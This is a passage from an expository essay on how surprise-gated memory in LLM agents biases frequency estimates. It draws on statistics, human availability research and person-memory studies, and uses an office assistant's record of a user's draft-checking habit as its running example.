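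27 / 0.9 = 30 and 19.4 / 0.02 = 970

which are the true totals. Shen, Chen and Yu (2020), in *Surprise sampling*, apply these weights to data chosen for their surprise. They prove that the estimates converge on the right answer even if the predictor that measured the surprise was wrong. What the method needs is the inclusion probability that the predictor produced for each record, and a memory system would have to log that at the time. (Prioritised replay, a technique in reinforcement learning, uses similar weights.)

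Weighting the records makes the estimates more variable. Chance alone could easily leave the assistant with 15 stored requests to check, or with 24, which would make the weighted total 750 or 1,200 instead of 970. The estimated waiver rate would still be tolerable, at 3.8 or 2.4 per cent. But any other estimate about the routine, such as how often the user shortens a draft, would be based on about 19 records that represent 970. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 46 weighted records provide about as much information as 21 equally weighted ones.

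Losses of this size are common in practice. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* applied such weights to hospital data on respiratory viruses, where only some patients received extra blood tests. For CK-MB, a marker of heart damage, 4,608 measured cases had an effective sample size of 1,363. Weighting raised the estimated share of positive virus tests from 8.01 to 11.06 per cent, and capping the most extreme weights lowered it to 8.61. Capping is a common way to make an estimate less variable, but *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* found in simulations that aggressive capping usually brings bias back.

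The method breaks down as r falls. If the assistant stored one check in a thousand, it would keep on average about one record of the 970 checks that followed the habit, and 38 per cent of the time it would keep none. The weighted estimate would then be that the user always waives her review. At r = 0, anomalies make up 100 per cent of the store for every base rate above zero, and there are no records of the habit to weight. The hospital study came close to this with another blood test, BNP. In 626 of the cases, the estimated chance that doctors would order the test was below 1 per cent, and only three of those cases had a result.

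A fixed threshold can easily produce an r of zero, because it never records an event that scores below it. The memory in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) comes close to that limit. It stores a concept only when surprise is high, and later trains a slower component on what it stored. The system recalled 99.2 per cent of fifty facts that people had taught it, even after it emptied the original store. Dropping repetitions does no harm to these facts, since each needs recording only once, but a rate can't be estimated without counting the repetitions.

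Correcting the bias is not always worthwhile. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) studies systems that choose which examples to learn from. Removing the bias this choice creates usually gave better statistical estimates, but leaving it in could help neural networks perform well on new cases. An assistant might learn to recognise urgent messages well from a store of exceptions, but to judge how often messages are urgent, it needs weights that correct the bias.

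### Can a record of errors be complete?

The best defence of surprise-gated memory is that a record of errors loses no information if the reader has the same predictor and knows that a missing entry means the event went as predicted. This applies even at r = 0, where weighting fails.

The idea dates back to at least 1951, when Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, asked a person to guess an unfamiliar text letter by letter. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Shannon wrote a dash for each correct guess and the true letter for each miss. He pointed out that an "identical twin" of the guesser could recover the whole text from this reduced version by making the same guesses and correcting the wrong ones with the letters he had written down.

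*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) states the general principle that a history can be reconstructed from the predictor, the events it predicted wrongly, and the times of those events. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describes a 1991 neural network built on this principle, in which each level passed only unexpected inputs up to the next and no information was lost.

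In principle, the defence works perfectly for the assistant. If the reader knows that there were 1,000 requests, that the predictor always expected a request to check, and that the 30 stored orders were the only exceptions, then the other 970 must have been requests to check. Even with the leaky gate described earlier, the error would be small. The three orders it missed would be counted as requests to check, so the estimated waiver rate would be 2.7 per cent instead of 3. The error of 58 per cent therefore comes from reading the store without the predictor and the total, not from discarding records alone.

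Engineers already rely on this. In *Event-based State Estimation* (2017), a sensor and a distant computer run the same predictor, and the sensor transmits a measurement only when the prediction is off by more than a set threshold. *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (2016) notes that receiving no update is also informative if communication is perfect. But a language model agent only partly meets these conditions.

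**Thresholds lose detail.** Shannon's dash means that the guess was exactly right, but a missing record in a thresholded memory means only that the prediction was close enough. If the assistant expects meetings to last 30 minutes and ignores errors below 10, it will never record the meetings of a user whose meetings always last 38 minutes. The reader will reconstruct each one as 8 minutes too short, and after fifty meetings the total will be short by more than six and a half hours. The office user's corrections to her drafts can go unrecorded in the same way.

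**Predictors change.** Shannon insisted that the twin be "mathematically, not just biologically identical". *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (Adler and Tang, 2026) explains why that is hard to achieve when the predictor is a language model. The same model can produce slightly different probabilities on different hardware, and in standard compression one wrongly decoded token can corrupt everything after it. Adler and Tang's method tolerates small mismatches but produces somewhat larger files, and recovery is impossible if the mismatch is arbitrary.

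Notes in plain English don't fail as abruptly, since each one makes sense without the others, but the meaning of a missing note depends on what the model predicted. Suppose the assistant's developer replaces its language model with one that has never seen this user and predicts that people usually send messages straight away. Under the old model, a missing note meant that she had checked the draft. The new model would infer that she had sent it without checking. Ordinary learning causes the same problem more slowly, because a missing note from March reflects what the model predicted in March.

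**The reader may have only the notes.** Someone who opens the file, or another agent that inherits it, doesn't have the predictor that determined what was surprising, and often has no total count either. How they interpret a missing note depends on what they assume about sampling. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* illustrates this with two models of a language learner. One assumes that its input reflects how people really talk, so it gives a construction it never encounters a probability near zero. The other doesn't make that assumption and draws no such conclusion from the absence. A surprise-gated store needs a third interpretation, in which absence means that the usual thing happened. An assistant that made the first model's assumption would take the lack of notes about checking as evidence that the user doesn't check.

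Nemori, the conversational memory that stores what its predictions missed, falls somewhere between these cases. The language model that answers questions can be the same one that made the predictions, and it sees some of the same facts, so part of what Nemori left out remains predictable. Working from Nemori's facts lowered A-MEM's accuracy on questions about time, but Ma and colleagues found that it raised the system's score on all other questions by 6.1 per cent. Under the defence, this is roughly what one would expect from a record that keeps the surprises but not always their dates.

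A predictor that reconstructs past events also tends to change them. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* models human memory as compressed traces that a generative network expands. In a simulation with 500 short stories, training brought the reconstructions closer to the stories the model had encoded, but distortions remained.

Most of these cases lack an equivalent of Shannon's dashes, a mark for each correct prediction. Keeping such marks would take few resources. The confidence scores in PreCoMem, the design by Zhong and colleagues, are a rough version of them. A later section covers what a practical system could keep.

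### Repetition is the evidence for a habit

So far r has been constant, but it falls over time in a system that learns. *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026), which describes a system for working out who is speaking in a recording, compares the system's gate to the orienting response, an animal's turn towards something new, which fades as the stimulus becomes familiar. This makes sense for voices, because the system needs to learn each one only once, but the repetitions that make a habit less surprising are also the evidence that the habit exists.

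Suppose a user always asks the assistant to check her drafts, and the assistant starts with no idea of her rate. After n such requests, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next request will be the same. If the gate keeps each request with a probability equal to the prediction error, 1/(n + 2), it will keep about six of the first 970 on average, and about half of those will come from the first forty. Doubling the history to 1,940 requests doubles the evidence for her habit but adds less than one record on average.

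Methods for detecting habits need the ordinary days. *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents* tests a proposed regularity, such as "when a client writes, she drafts a reply before noon", by counting the days on which the trigger occurred and the behaviour followed (n_f) and the days on which it did not (n_v):

confidence = n_f / (n_f + n_v)

lift = confidence / base rate of the behaviour

Checking lift guards against false patterns. If she drafts replies before noon on 97 per cent of all days, a confidence of 97 per cent gives a lift of 1, which means her drafting doesn't depend on the client's message. The system doesn't count days with no observations. Suppose a gate like the assistant's, with a at 0.9 and r at 0.02, had filtered the daily records. For a regularity that held on 97 days out of 100, the records would keep about two days that fit it and three that broke it. Its confidence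 would drop from 97 to about 42 per cent, and the system might well reject a habit the user almost never breaks.

Habits are hard to infer even without a surprise gate. *HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains histories for 114 synthetic users, in which no single session establishes a habit, and four-choice questions about what each user would want. The best of eight memory methods averaged 33.61 per cent, against 25 for guessing. With the same language model, a compressed version of the whole history scored 41.98. Performance stayed limited even when Zhang and colleagues gave the model the relevant sessions directly, so an agent needs to keep routine sessions for this task, but keeping them is far from enough.

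### A predictor built on the average person

The bias reverses in the earlier case, where the assistant has no notes on its user and expects nine in ten of her requests to be orders to send at once. If it keeps each request with a probability equal to the prediction error, it will store 90 per cent of her 970 requests to check and 10 per cent of her 30 orders to send at once. That makes 873 records of the habit and three of the exception, so exceptions make up 0.3 per cent of the store, about a ninth of their true share. The same formula applies, but a/r has fallen from well above 1 to one ninth.

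This store captures the habit only because the habit is unusual. The assistant keeps very little about the ways the user resembles most people. If she likes short emails, as most people do, and insists on fax confirmations, as almost nobody does, her file will be largely about faxes. Each record is accurate, but together they describe how she differs from an average user. An agent that treats them as a description of her will greatly overestimate how eccentric she is.

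## Do people misjudge how often memorable events happen?

People sometimes misjudge how often memorable events happen, though less consistently than textbooks suggest. Psychologists have studied the question for fifty years under the name of availability, which means the ease with which examples come to mind. People may use this ease to judge how frequent something is. That usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something else makes examples easy to recall. People also seem to keep a fairly good running count of what they encounter, while most surprise-gated memories have no comparable count.

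### Famous names and the letter K

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, played people recordings of 39 names. In some recordings, 19 of the names belonged to very famous women and 20 to less famous men, and in others the sexes were reversed. One group of 86 listeners wrote down every name they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether they had heard more men's or women's names, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

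The inclusion probability, in the sense used for the office assistant's store, was about 65 per cent for a famous name and 42 per cent for a less famous one. The ratio is 1.5, compared with 45 for the assistant's gate. A ratio of 1.5 was enough to mislead most listeners because the true numbers, 19 and 20, were so close. If 30 of 1,000 requests were orders to send at once, the same ratio would raise their apparent share only from 3 to about 4.5 per cent. Another difference is that listeners remembered the famous names because they were familiar, which is nearly the opposite of being surprising.

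In the better-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, and K is about twice as common there. Yet 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as third. Paying people for accuracy made no difference. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in the middle.

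FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a successful 2016 replication of this result with about 2,900 participants, who again judged too often that the letters were more common in first place than in third. It is less certain what the result shows about memory, because the five letters are unusual. Most English consonants, 12 out of 20, are more common in first place than in third. Someone who knew this about consonants in general, but nothing about K, would make the same mistake.

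Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, therefore tested a wider range of letters, in German, comparing first place with second. They first checked how easily words came to mind. For every letter, people produced at least as many words with it in first place as in second, so if people relied on availability, they would judge every letter at least as common in first place as in second. Instead, their judgements broadly followed the true order, although they overestimated low proportions and underestimated high ones.

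### Causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, took the question out of the laboratory. They asked students to estimate how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. To give one group of students a sense of scale, they told them that motor accidents killed 50,000. Some of that group's average estimates were:

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate |
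|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues described two biases. In the primary bias, people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, so their estimates spanned a much narrower range than the actual death tolls. In the secondary bias, causes with similar death tolls received very different estimates. Homicide kills about half as many people as diabetes, but the students thought it killed four times as many. They still underestimated homicide deaths in absolute terms, so when Lichtenstein and colleagues list homicide among the overestimated causes, they mean relative to the general trend.

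The absolute numbers deserve little weight in any case. A second group, told instead that electrocution killed 1,000 people, estimated that botulism killed 88. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked about lethality in four formally equivalent ways and found that people seemed to greatly overestimate or underestimate it depending on the wording, but ranked the causes in much the same order.

Lichtenstein and colleagues traced the secondary bias partly to the news. In 184 days of a local newspaper, they found no reported deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. Homicide was 23 per cent less common than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often. The team also tried to correct the bias by having thirty students read that memorable and well-publicised deaths are easy to overestimate, and that they should try not to let this sway them. These students did no better than students who had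 not read this. A second attempt, with worked examples and the earlier wrong answers to improve on, also failed.

For decades, textbooks used this study to show that vivid news distorts people's sense of risk. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the original 1978 data and two later datasets, from Germany and Switzerland, covering the same causes of death. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three, but people ranked these deaths too high only in the 1978 data. Across the three datasets, the evidence favoured no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes by about seven to one. Pachur compared ranks rather than numbers, so the analysis could have missed subtler distortions.

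The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their judgements in all three countries. Pachur concludes that people consider where an example came from and discount those from the news. If so, they were partly correcting for selection, at least when its source was as obvious as a newspaper, but a note in an assistant's file usually has no label showing how it was selected.

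### Ease, number, or a noisy count

"Availability" covers at least two processes. A person might judge how common something is by counting the examples they recall, or by how easy it felt to recall them. The two usually agree. Tversky and Kahneman gave people seven seconds to guess how many flowers, Russian novelists or similar items they could name in two minutes, and the guesses had a correlation of 0.93 with the numbers other people actually named.

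In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) separated the effect of how much people recall from the effect of how easily they recall it. They asked people to recall either six occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of their own assertiveness, yet they rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that such occasions were few. When the experimenters gave people another explanation for the difficulty, distracting music, people relied instead on how much they had recalled, and twelve examples made them feel more assertive than six (Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli, 1998).

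Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled many studies of this kind and found a moderate effect, about 0.4 standard deviations, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. However, the original experiment has not replicated well. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) cites two failures, one in a large, nationally representative American sample and one in the first preregistered direct replication. Those two tests seem more reliable than an average of many small studies, so the effect may be much weaker than reported, or may depend on conditions nobody has identified.

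When a search returns ten notes, a language model gets examples it can count but no information about how hard they were to find. The counting version of availability in people is therefore the closer parallel.

Both versions assume that people judge frequency from examples. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested them against two alternatives by asking 110 students in Berlin which of two causes of death, cancers or infections was more common. The four candidates were:

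- **Recall:** people count the cases they remember in their social circle.
- **Fluency:** people go by how easily they process the name of the risk, which Hertwig and colleagues estimated from how often it appeared in print.
- **Regressed frequency:** people keep a roughly accurate count, but their estimates shrink towards the average.
- **Risk category:** people know only that, say, diseases kill more than natural hazards, and judge each risk by its category.

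Recall and regressed frequency matched the students' choices best overall, and did almost equally well. This is awkward because recall involves a handful of remembered cases, while regressed frequency involves a nearly complete tally.

Noisy estimates tend to drift towards the middle, so the primary bias, overestimating botulism and underestimating heart disease, could appear even if memory didn't favour botulism. Suppose someone watched all 1,000 of the office user's requests and kept an unbiased but noisy tally. With two kinds of request, the average share is 50 per cent. If the estimate moved 10 per cent of the way towards that average, the amount Hertwig and colleagues assumed, 3 per cent would become 7.7 per cent. With the 70 per cent that Sedlmeier and colleagues took from an older study of letters, it would become 36 per cent. An overestimate of something rare is therefore weak evidence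 that memory favoured it. The secondary bias is better evidence, since noise alone wouldn't separate homicide from diabetes, but it failed to replicate.

### A count that people keep without trying

The idea of a nearly complete tally comes from Lynn Hasher and Rose Zacks, who argued in papers from 1979 and 1984 that people automatically record how often things happen, without intent and with little effort, much as they record where and in what order things happen. Sedlmeier and colleagues cite studies in which people's judgements of how often they had encountered particular letters and words closely followed the true frequencies.

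Tversky and Kahneman had similarly written that availability is only one of the ways people judge repetition, and that with many repetitions people may instead work from a rate or a general picture of the pattern. Their example was an experiment with 1,000 trials in which a red, blue or green light comes on. They noted that people in studies of that kind are quite accurate about relative frequencies. A human secretary who had handled the 1,000 requests would probably know that the user nearly always checks her drafts, even if the only requests she could describe in detail were a few of the exceptions.

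Lichtenstein and colleagues' own data also support this. When they repeated their test with pairs of English words and pairs of occupations, the correlation between judged and true ratios was 0.90 for words and 0.81 for occupations, compared with 0.69 for causes of death. People see thousands of words a day, in roughly the proportions in which writers use them. They encounter deaths rarely, and often through reports that someone else selected. An office assistant sees every request, so its initial sample is representative, as people's is for words, but a surprise gate leaves it with a selected sample more like the one people have for deaths.

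Hertwig and colleagues report, however, that Zacks and Hasher revised the claim that people count events automatically in 2002, calling the record "an inevitable consequence of attending to events". The count then depends on attention, and people attend least to habitual events. Someone who locks the front door every morning may not remember whether she did so today, but she would still say, correctly, that she nearly always does.

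### The best and worst outcomes

The studies so far asked people for judgements, mostly about how common something is. Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan and Marcia Spetch tested whether the same kind of memory bias affects choices between risky and safe options. In their experiments, people chose repeatedly between doors on a screen and learned from experience how many points each one was worth. A typical safe door always gave 20 points, while the risky door beside it gave 40 points half the time and nothing otherwise. With another pair of doors, people lost these amounts instead of gaining them.

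Both doors in a pair have the same average outcome, so a person with an accurate memory has no strong reason to prefer either. In two papers from 2014, Ludvig, Madan and Spetch found that people gambled more for gains than for losses. They proposed that people give too much weight to the most extreme outcomes in the setting, here the win of 40 and the loss of 40. When they changed the other doors so that the same outcome was no longer the best or worst available, it no longer had this effect on people's choices.

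They then tested memory by asking which outcome came to mind first for each door and how often each outcome had occurred. People tended to name the extreme outcome first and to judge it more frequent than it had been. Those with a stronger memory bias also showed more of the corresponding preference in their choices. This correlation across individuals doesn't prove that memory drove the choices, but it connects what people recall, how common they think it is, and what they do, which most studies measure separately.

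The people in these experiments overweighted outcomes for being the best or the worst, not for being surprising in the senses defined earlier. Each outcome of the risky door had a probability of one half, so each carried 1 bit of surprisal. The prediction errors were also equal in size, since 40 and 0 are both 20 points from the average of 20. A surprise-gated memory using either measure would have given both outcomes the same score.

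### Does human memory favour surprise?

In some experiments, people remember surprising events better. In 2018, Nina Rouhani, Kenneth Norman and Yael Niv showed people a series of pictures, each paired with a reward, and had them learn what each category of picture was worth on average. In a later test, people recognised a picture better if its reward had been further from what they expected, whether higher or lower.

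Large prediction errors also made people revise their estimates of value faster. But how much someone revised an estimate did not predict how well they remembered the picture. Rouhani, Norman and Niv concluded that two separate mechanisms were probably at work, one that stores the episode and one that updates an average. Nemori, which records what its predictions missed, resembles the first, and the small weight changes in Titans resemble the second.

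Expected events can also have an advantage in memory. In a study published in 2022, Jörn Alexander Quent, Andrea Greve and Richard Henson placed objects around a virtual kitchen, some where people would expect them, some in odd places and some in between. People remembered very expected and very unexpected locations best and those in the middle worst, a U-shaped pattern.

The two ends of the U probably have different causes. An object in a strange place violates a prediction, which may strengthen memory of the episode. An object in its usual place fits what people already know about kitchens, so they can connect it to that knowledge or, if they forget it, make a good guess about where it was. This second advantage depends on still having the knowledge at recall. It parallels the defence of surprise-gated memory illustrated by Shannon's identical twin, in which the reader fills the gaps with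 the same predictor that was used to choose what to leave out.

A simple surprise gate reproduces only the unexpected end of the U-shaped memory curve. People and machines both have trouble remembering events in the middle. For example, a user's request for a shorter draft than normal is mildly unusual, so it doesn't stand out and can't be reconstructed from the user's regular habits.

### A fast memory and a slow one

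The standard explanation for why people would have one mechanism for episodes and another for averages is the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in 1995. They proposed that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, learns quickly and stores individual episodes, keeping similar ones apart. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly. Each experience changes its connections only a little, so it gradually stores what many experiences have in common.

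Their argument for needing both came from artificial neural networks. They took a network that had learned facts about animals and plants, including that birds fly, and taught it about penguins, which swim instead of flying. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned the new facts quickly, but its knowledge of other animals got worse. When they mixed the penguin facts with continued training on everything else, it learned about penguins more slowly and kept what it knew. They suggested that the hippocampus solves this problem by storing the new episode and replaying it to the neocortex many times, in between other experiences.

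The user's order to send at once is an exception, like the penguin among birds. In this theory, a system can safely learn an exception because it keeps seeing ordinary cases too. If its slow component trains only on what a surprise gate has stored, that component sees the exceptions without the ordinary cases.

The brain may not replay experience evenly either. In a 2016 update of the theory, Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland argued that the hippocampus can replay rare but important events more often than they occurred, so what the slow system learns does not simply reflect how often things happen. They presented this as an advantage, since an animal should be able to learn from a single encounter with a predator. But the slow system may also come to overestimate how common predators are, unless something else keeps track of their actual frequency.

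### When it pays to recall extremes too often

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu made the case in 2018 that such over-representation can be rational. Their starting point is that people deciding what to do can imagine only a few of the possible outcomes. If those few are a fair sample, they will usually leave out the rare disaster that ought to settle the matter. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu asked which outcomes a person should bring to mind to get the best estimate of an action's value from a small sample. In simplified form, their answer is to draw each outcome o with probability

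q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where p(o) is the outcome's true probability, u(o) is its value and ū is the average value of the action. An outcome comes to mind more often if it is likely, and also if it is much better or worse than average. To make up for this, the person then gives each imagined outcome a weight of p(o)/q(o), so that the over-sampled ones count for less. This is the same correction as inverse-probability weighting.

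Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to send messages without showing them to the user. In 99 cases out of 100, this saves the user a minute. In the other case, it causes a mistake that takes 500 minutes to repair. On average, sending without review wastes 4.01 minutes of the user's time per message, so the assistant should show the user each draft. But if it imagines ten outcomes, drawn at random with their true probabilities, there is a 90 per cent chance that none is the mistake, in which case it will wrongly decide to send without review.

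Under the formula, mistakes make up half of the imagined outcomes on average. The assistant gives each harmless outcome a weight of 1.98 and each mistake a weight of 0.02. If five of the ten outcomes are mistakes, the weighted average is exactly −4.01 minutes. The assistant makes the right decision whenever at least two of the ten are mistakes, which happens 99 per cent of the time.

The method is still biased when it uses very few samples. The estimate is a weighted average, so the weight cancels out when the assistant imagines only one outcome. Half the time, the assistant would value the action at −500 minutes, which is far too low. It would still decide correctly half the time, compared with 1 per cent of the time with one fair sample. A mind that can draw only a few samples accepts a biased estimate in return for noticing the outcomes that matter. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue that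 this trade-off explains why people overweight extreme outcomes, including in the experiments with doors.

The defence applies to a surprise-gated memory only if the agent can also judge the stakes of each outcome and roughly how common it is. The formula favours outcomes with high stakes, and surprise is a poor stand-in for stakes. A random reference number, for example, is highly surprising but harmless to forget. The formula also contains p(o), so the agent needs a rough estimate of how common each outcome is, both to draw the samples and to weight them afterwards. People may get that estimate from the count they keep without trying. An agent that stored only the striking cases would have no way to weight them, and if it were asked how often sending without review goes wrong, it would answer "about half the time".

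## Do surprising acts distort people's impressions of one another?

People find it unusually easy to recall someone's out-of-character acts. Their overall impression of the person is less skewed than their recall, because they often form it while learning about the person rather than later from the acts they remember. This impression is the closest human equivalent of an agent's user model.

### Recalling what doesn't fit

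Across three experiments in *Person memory*, Hastie and Kumar (1979) gave 96 undergraduates an impression of a character's personality and a list of sentences describing the character's actions. Some acts fitted the impression, some contradicted it and some were neutral. The students recalled the contradictory acts much better than the others. The fewer contradictory acts the list contained, the more likely a student was to recall each one.

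In a later experiment of this kind, reported in *The closed-mindedness that wasn't*, Kemmelmeier (2015) asked 121 students to form an impression of a man called Bob from 24 acts. For some students, twelve acts suggested that Bob was intelligent, such as winning a chess tournament. Six suggested that he wasn't, such as failing an aptitude test, and six were neutral. For the other students, most of the acts made him look unintelligent. The students recalled 53 per cent of the acts that went against the majority, compared with 37 per cent of the majority acts and 37 per cent of the neutral ones.

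A third of the acts relevant to Bob's intelligence were out of character, but these made up about 42 per cent of the relevant acts that students recalled. An out-of-character act was therefore about 1.4 times as likely to come to mind as a typical one, which is close to the ratio for famous names in Tversky and Kahneman's recordings. The students hadn't forgotten the other acts. When Kemmelmeier mixed the original acts with new ones, they recognised about 95 per cent of the originals and wrongly accepted only 2 per cent of the new ones. The bias was mostly in what came to mind, whereas a surprise gate prevents routine acts from being stored at all.

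The standard explanation is that people try to make sense of acts that don't fit their idea of a person. *A dissociação dos efeitos das expectativas nas impressões e memória de pessoas* (Garcia-Marques, Hamilton and colleagues, 2003), a review in Portuguese, describes the proposed process. People connect an expected act to their idea of the person and give it little more thought. They think about an unexpected act for longer and compare it with what they already know, which links it to earlier acts in memory. When they later try to recall everything, they follow these links from one act to another, and they reach the unexpected acts more often because more links lead to them.

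Several findings support this account. People take longer to process unexpected acts, and they look for reasons for those acts but not for expected ones. After recalling an expected act, they tend to recall an unexpected one next. In an experiment that Garcia-Marques and colleagues describe, people had to keep a nine-digit number in mind, either while they learned about the person or while they recalled the acts. In both cases, they no longer recalled unexpected acts better than expected ones.

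A surprise gate gives unexpected events the same priority but doesn't necessarily record why they happened. The office assistant might record that its user sent a message at once but leave out that a client was waiting on the phone. Without that reason, the record wouldn't limit what a later reader could infer from the exception.

### When expected acts have the advantage

In 1992, Charles Stangor and David McMillan published a meta-analysis of memory for expected and unexpected information about people. People recalled unexpected information better in free recall tests, where they write down whatever they remember. In recognition tests, where they say whether they have seen an item before, they were more inclined to say yes to expected items, including ones they had never seen. The result therefore depends partly on whether researchers separate memory from guessing.

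*The reciprocal relationship between episodic memory and future thinking* (Patel, McCurdy and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that shows how much guessing could affect memory scores. In it, 23 students learned the main trait of each of 16 people, then predicted which of two acts each person would perform. They chose the act that fitted the trait 83 per cent of the time, then learned what the person had done. Later, when they had to pick the true act from the same pair, they were right 89 per cent of the time if it fitted the trait and 69 per cent if it did not. Free recall did not differ significantly between the two kinds of act.

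Guessing alone could produce that gap. If the students remembered 58 per cent of each kind of act, and guessed the fitting act 74 per cent of the time when they didn't remember, they would score 89 per cent on fitting acts and 69 per cent on surprising ones. Patel and colleagues instead suggest that fitting acts are easier to integrate with what people already know. The recognition scores can't rule out either explanation.

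A second meta-analysis from 1992, by Rojahn and Pettigrew, found that the memory advantage of unexpected acts was largest when people had learned only one main trait, there was no irrelevant information, and unexpected acts were relatively rare. The advantage tends to be weaker for groups, probably because people expect one person to behave consistently but allow the members of a group to differ. It also depends on having attention to spare. In *Cognitive Organization of Impressions*, people recalled unexpected acts better than expected ones when the information concerned one trait, but recalled both equally well when it concerned several.

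An office user shows many traits, and much of what she does has nothing to do with any given one, so a human assistant might remember her exceptions less well than these experiments suggest. But her exceptions are also much rarer than Bob's, which might make them easier to remember.

Which acts seem unexpected can also change as people learn more. In another of Kemmelmeier's experiments, students first read that Bob was either very intelligent or below average, then saw a list of acts that mostly confirmed or mostly contradicted this. Overall, they recalled 35 per cent of both the acts that fitted the description and those that did not. But students with a strong desire for order recalled more of whichever kind was rarer in the list, even when the rarer acts matched the description. Kemmelmeier argues that they were trying to hold on to their original belief. Alternatively, the list may have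 given them a new expectation, so that acts matching the old one became surprising.

### Judging at the time or judging from memory

Studies have often found little connection between what people recall about someone and how they judge them. A person who remembers mostly bad things about a colleague does not necessarily think badly of her. Hastie and Park (1986) explained this by distinguishing "on-line" judgements, which people make as information arrives, from memory-based judgements, which they make afterwards from what they can recall.

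For example, a manager who is considering a colleague for promotion will revise her opinion at every meeting. By the end of the year she has made up her mind, even if she has forgotten most of the meetings. A manager who doesn't think about promotion until someone asks him has to search his memory for relevant incidents. If the colleague's one angry outburst comes to mind first, it may affect his answer much more than it affects hers.

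Hastie and Park compared five possible relationships between memory and judgement, which lead to different expectations about how recall and judgement should correlate:

| Model | How it works | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | People judge from the evidence they recall | Positive |
| Independent processing | People judge as evidence arrives, separately from storing it | None |
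| Biased retrieval | A judgement makes supporting evidence easier to recall | Positive |
| Biased encoding | An early judgement leads people to store supporting evidence better | Positive |
| Incongruity-biased encoding | An early judgement leads people to store conflicting evidence better | Negative |

Only the availability model describes a memory-based judgement, and Hastie and Park found that such judgements correlated directly with recall. Any of the other four models may apply to a running judgement, so its correlation with recall is harder to predict, but it was usually about zero. Even a positive correlation doesn't show that memories produced the judgement, because in two of the models the judgement comes first and affects the memories.

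The idea soon spread to politics, where Lodge and colleagues compared the two accounts for voters in *An Impression Driven Model of Candidate Evaluation*. If voters keep a running impression, they can have a considered opinion of a candidate long after forgetting the policies behind it. A survey that asks for their reasons will then collect only what they happen to remember.

Leonel Garcia-Marques and David Hamilton found that people's recall of someone's acts can diverge from their judgement of that person. They gave people a list of acts by someone in a stereotyped occupation, such as a librarian, whom people expect to be cultured, or a waiter, whom they expect not to be. A third of the acts fitted the stereotype, a third contradicted it and a third were irrelevant. People who had been forming an impression recalled more of the contradictory acts than of the fitting ones. But they estimated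 that the fitting acts had been more frequent, and their judgements of the person also leaned towards the stereotype.

So these people overestimated how often the routine acts occurred, although they recalled the surprising ones better. Garcia-Marques and Hamilton explain this with two kinds of memory search. To list specific acts, people follow the links between one act and another, which makes surprising acts easier to recall. To estimate a frequency, they go by how strongly memory as a whole responds to a question such as "Is he cultured?", and expected acts add more to that response because they are more strongly connected to the person. Keeping a nine-digit number in mind removed the recall advantage of the surprising acts but didn't affect the frequency estimates.

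Recalled acts can still affect a judgement. In a follow-up experiment, people saw some of the acts again just before they estimated frequencies. Their bias towards the stereotype weakened if those acts contradicted it and strengthened if they fitted it. Students in one of Kemmelmeier's experiments rated Bob's intelligence at 5.02 out of 7 if most of his acts were intelligent and 4.29 if most were not. But students who recalled relatively more of the exceptions gave less extreme ratings, with correlations of just over 0.3. They rated Bob before the recall test, so the test can't have caused this.

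Recall tests may also miss part of the connection between memory and judgement. In *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, Moser (1992) argued that asking people to repeat the original information doesn't capture what was in their minds when they judged. A measure based on what people generated themselves showed a relationship with judgement that an ordinary recall test did not. A near-zero correlation between recall and judgement is therefore weaker evidence that memory and judgement are independent than it first appears.

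### What an agent can learn from a running judgement

An agent that searches its notes to decide whether a user likes to check drafts is making a memory-based judgement, so any bias in what it stored or what the search returned will affect its answer. If the agent instead updates an estimate after every request, before the gate filters what gets stored, the estimated rate of immediate sending can stay near the true 3 per cent, even though exceptions make up 58 per cent of its records.

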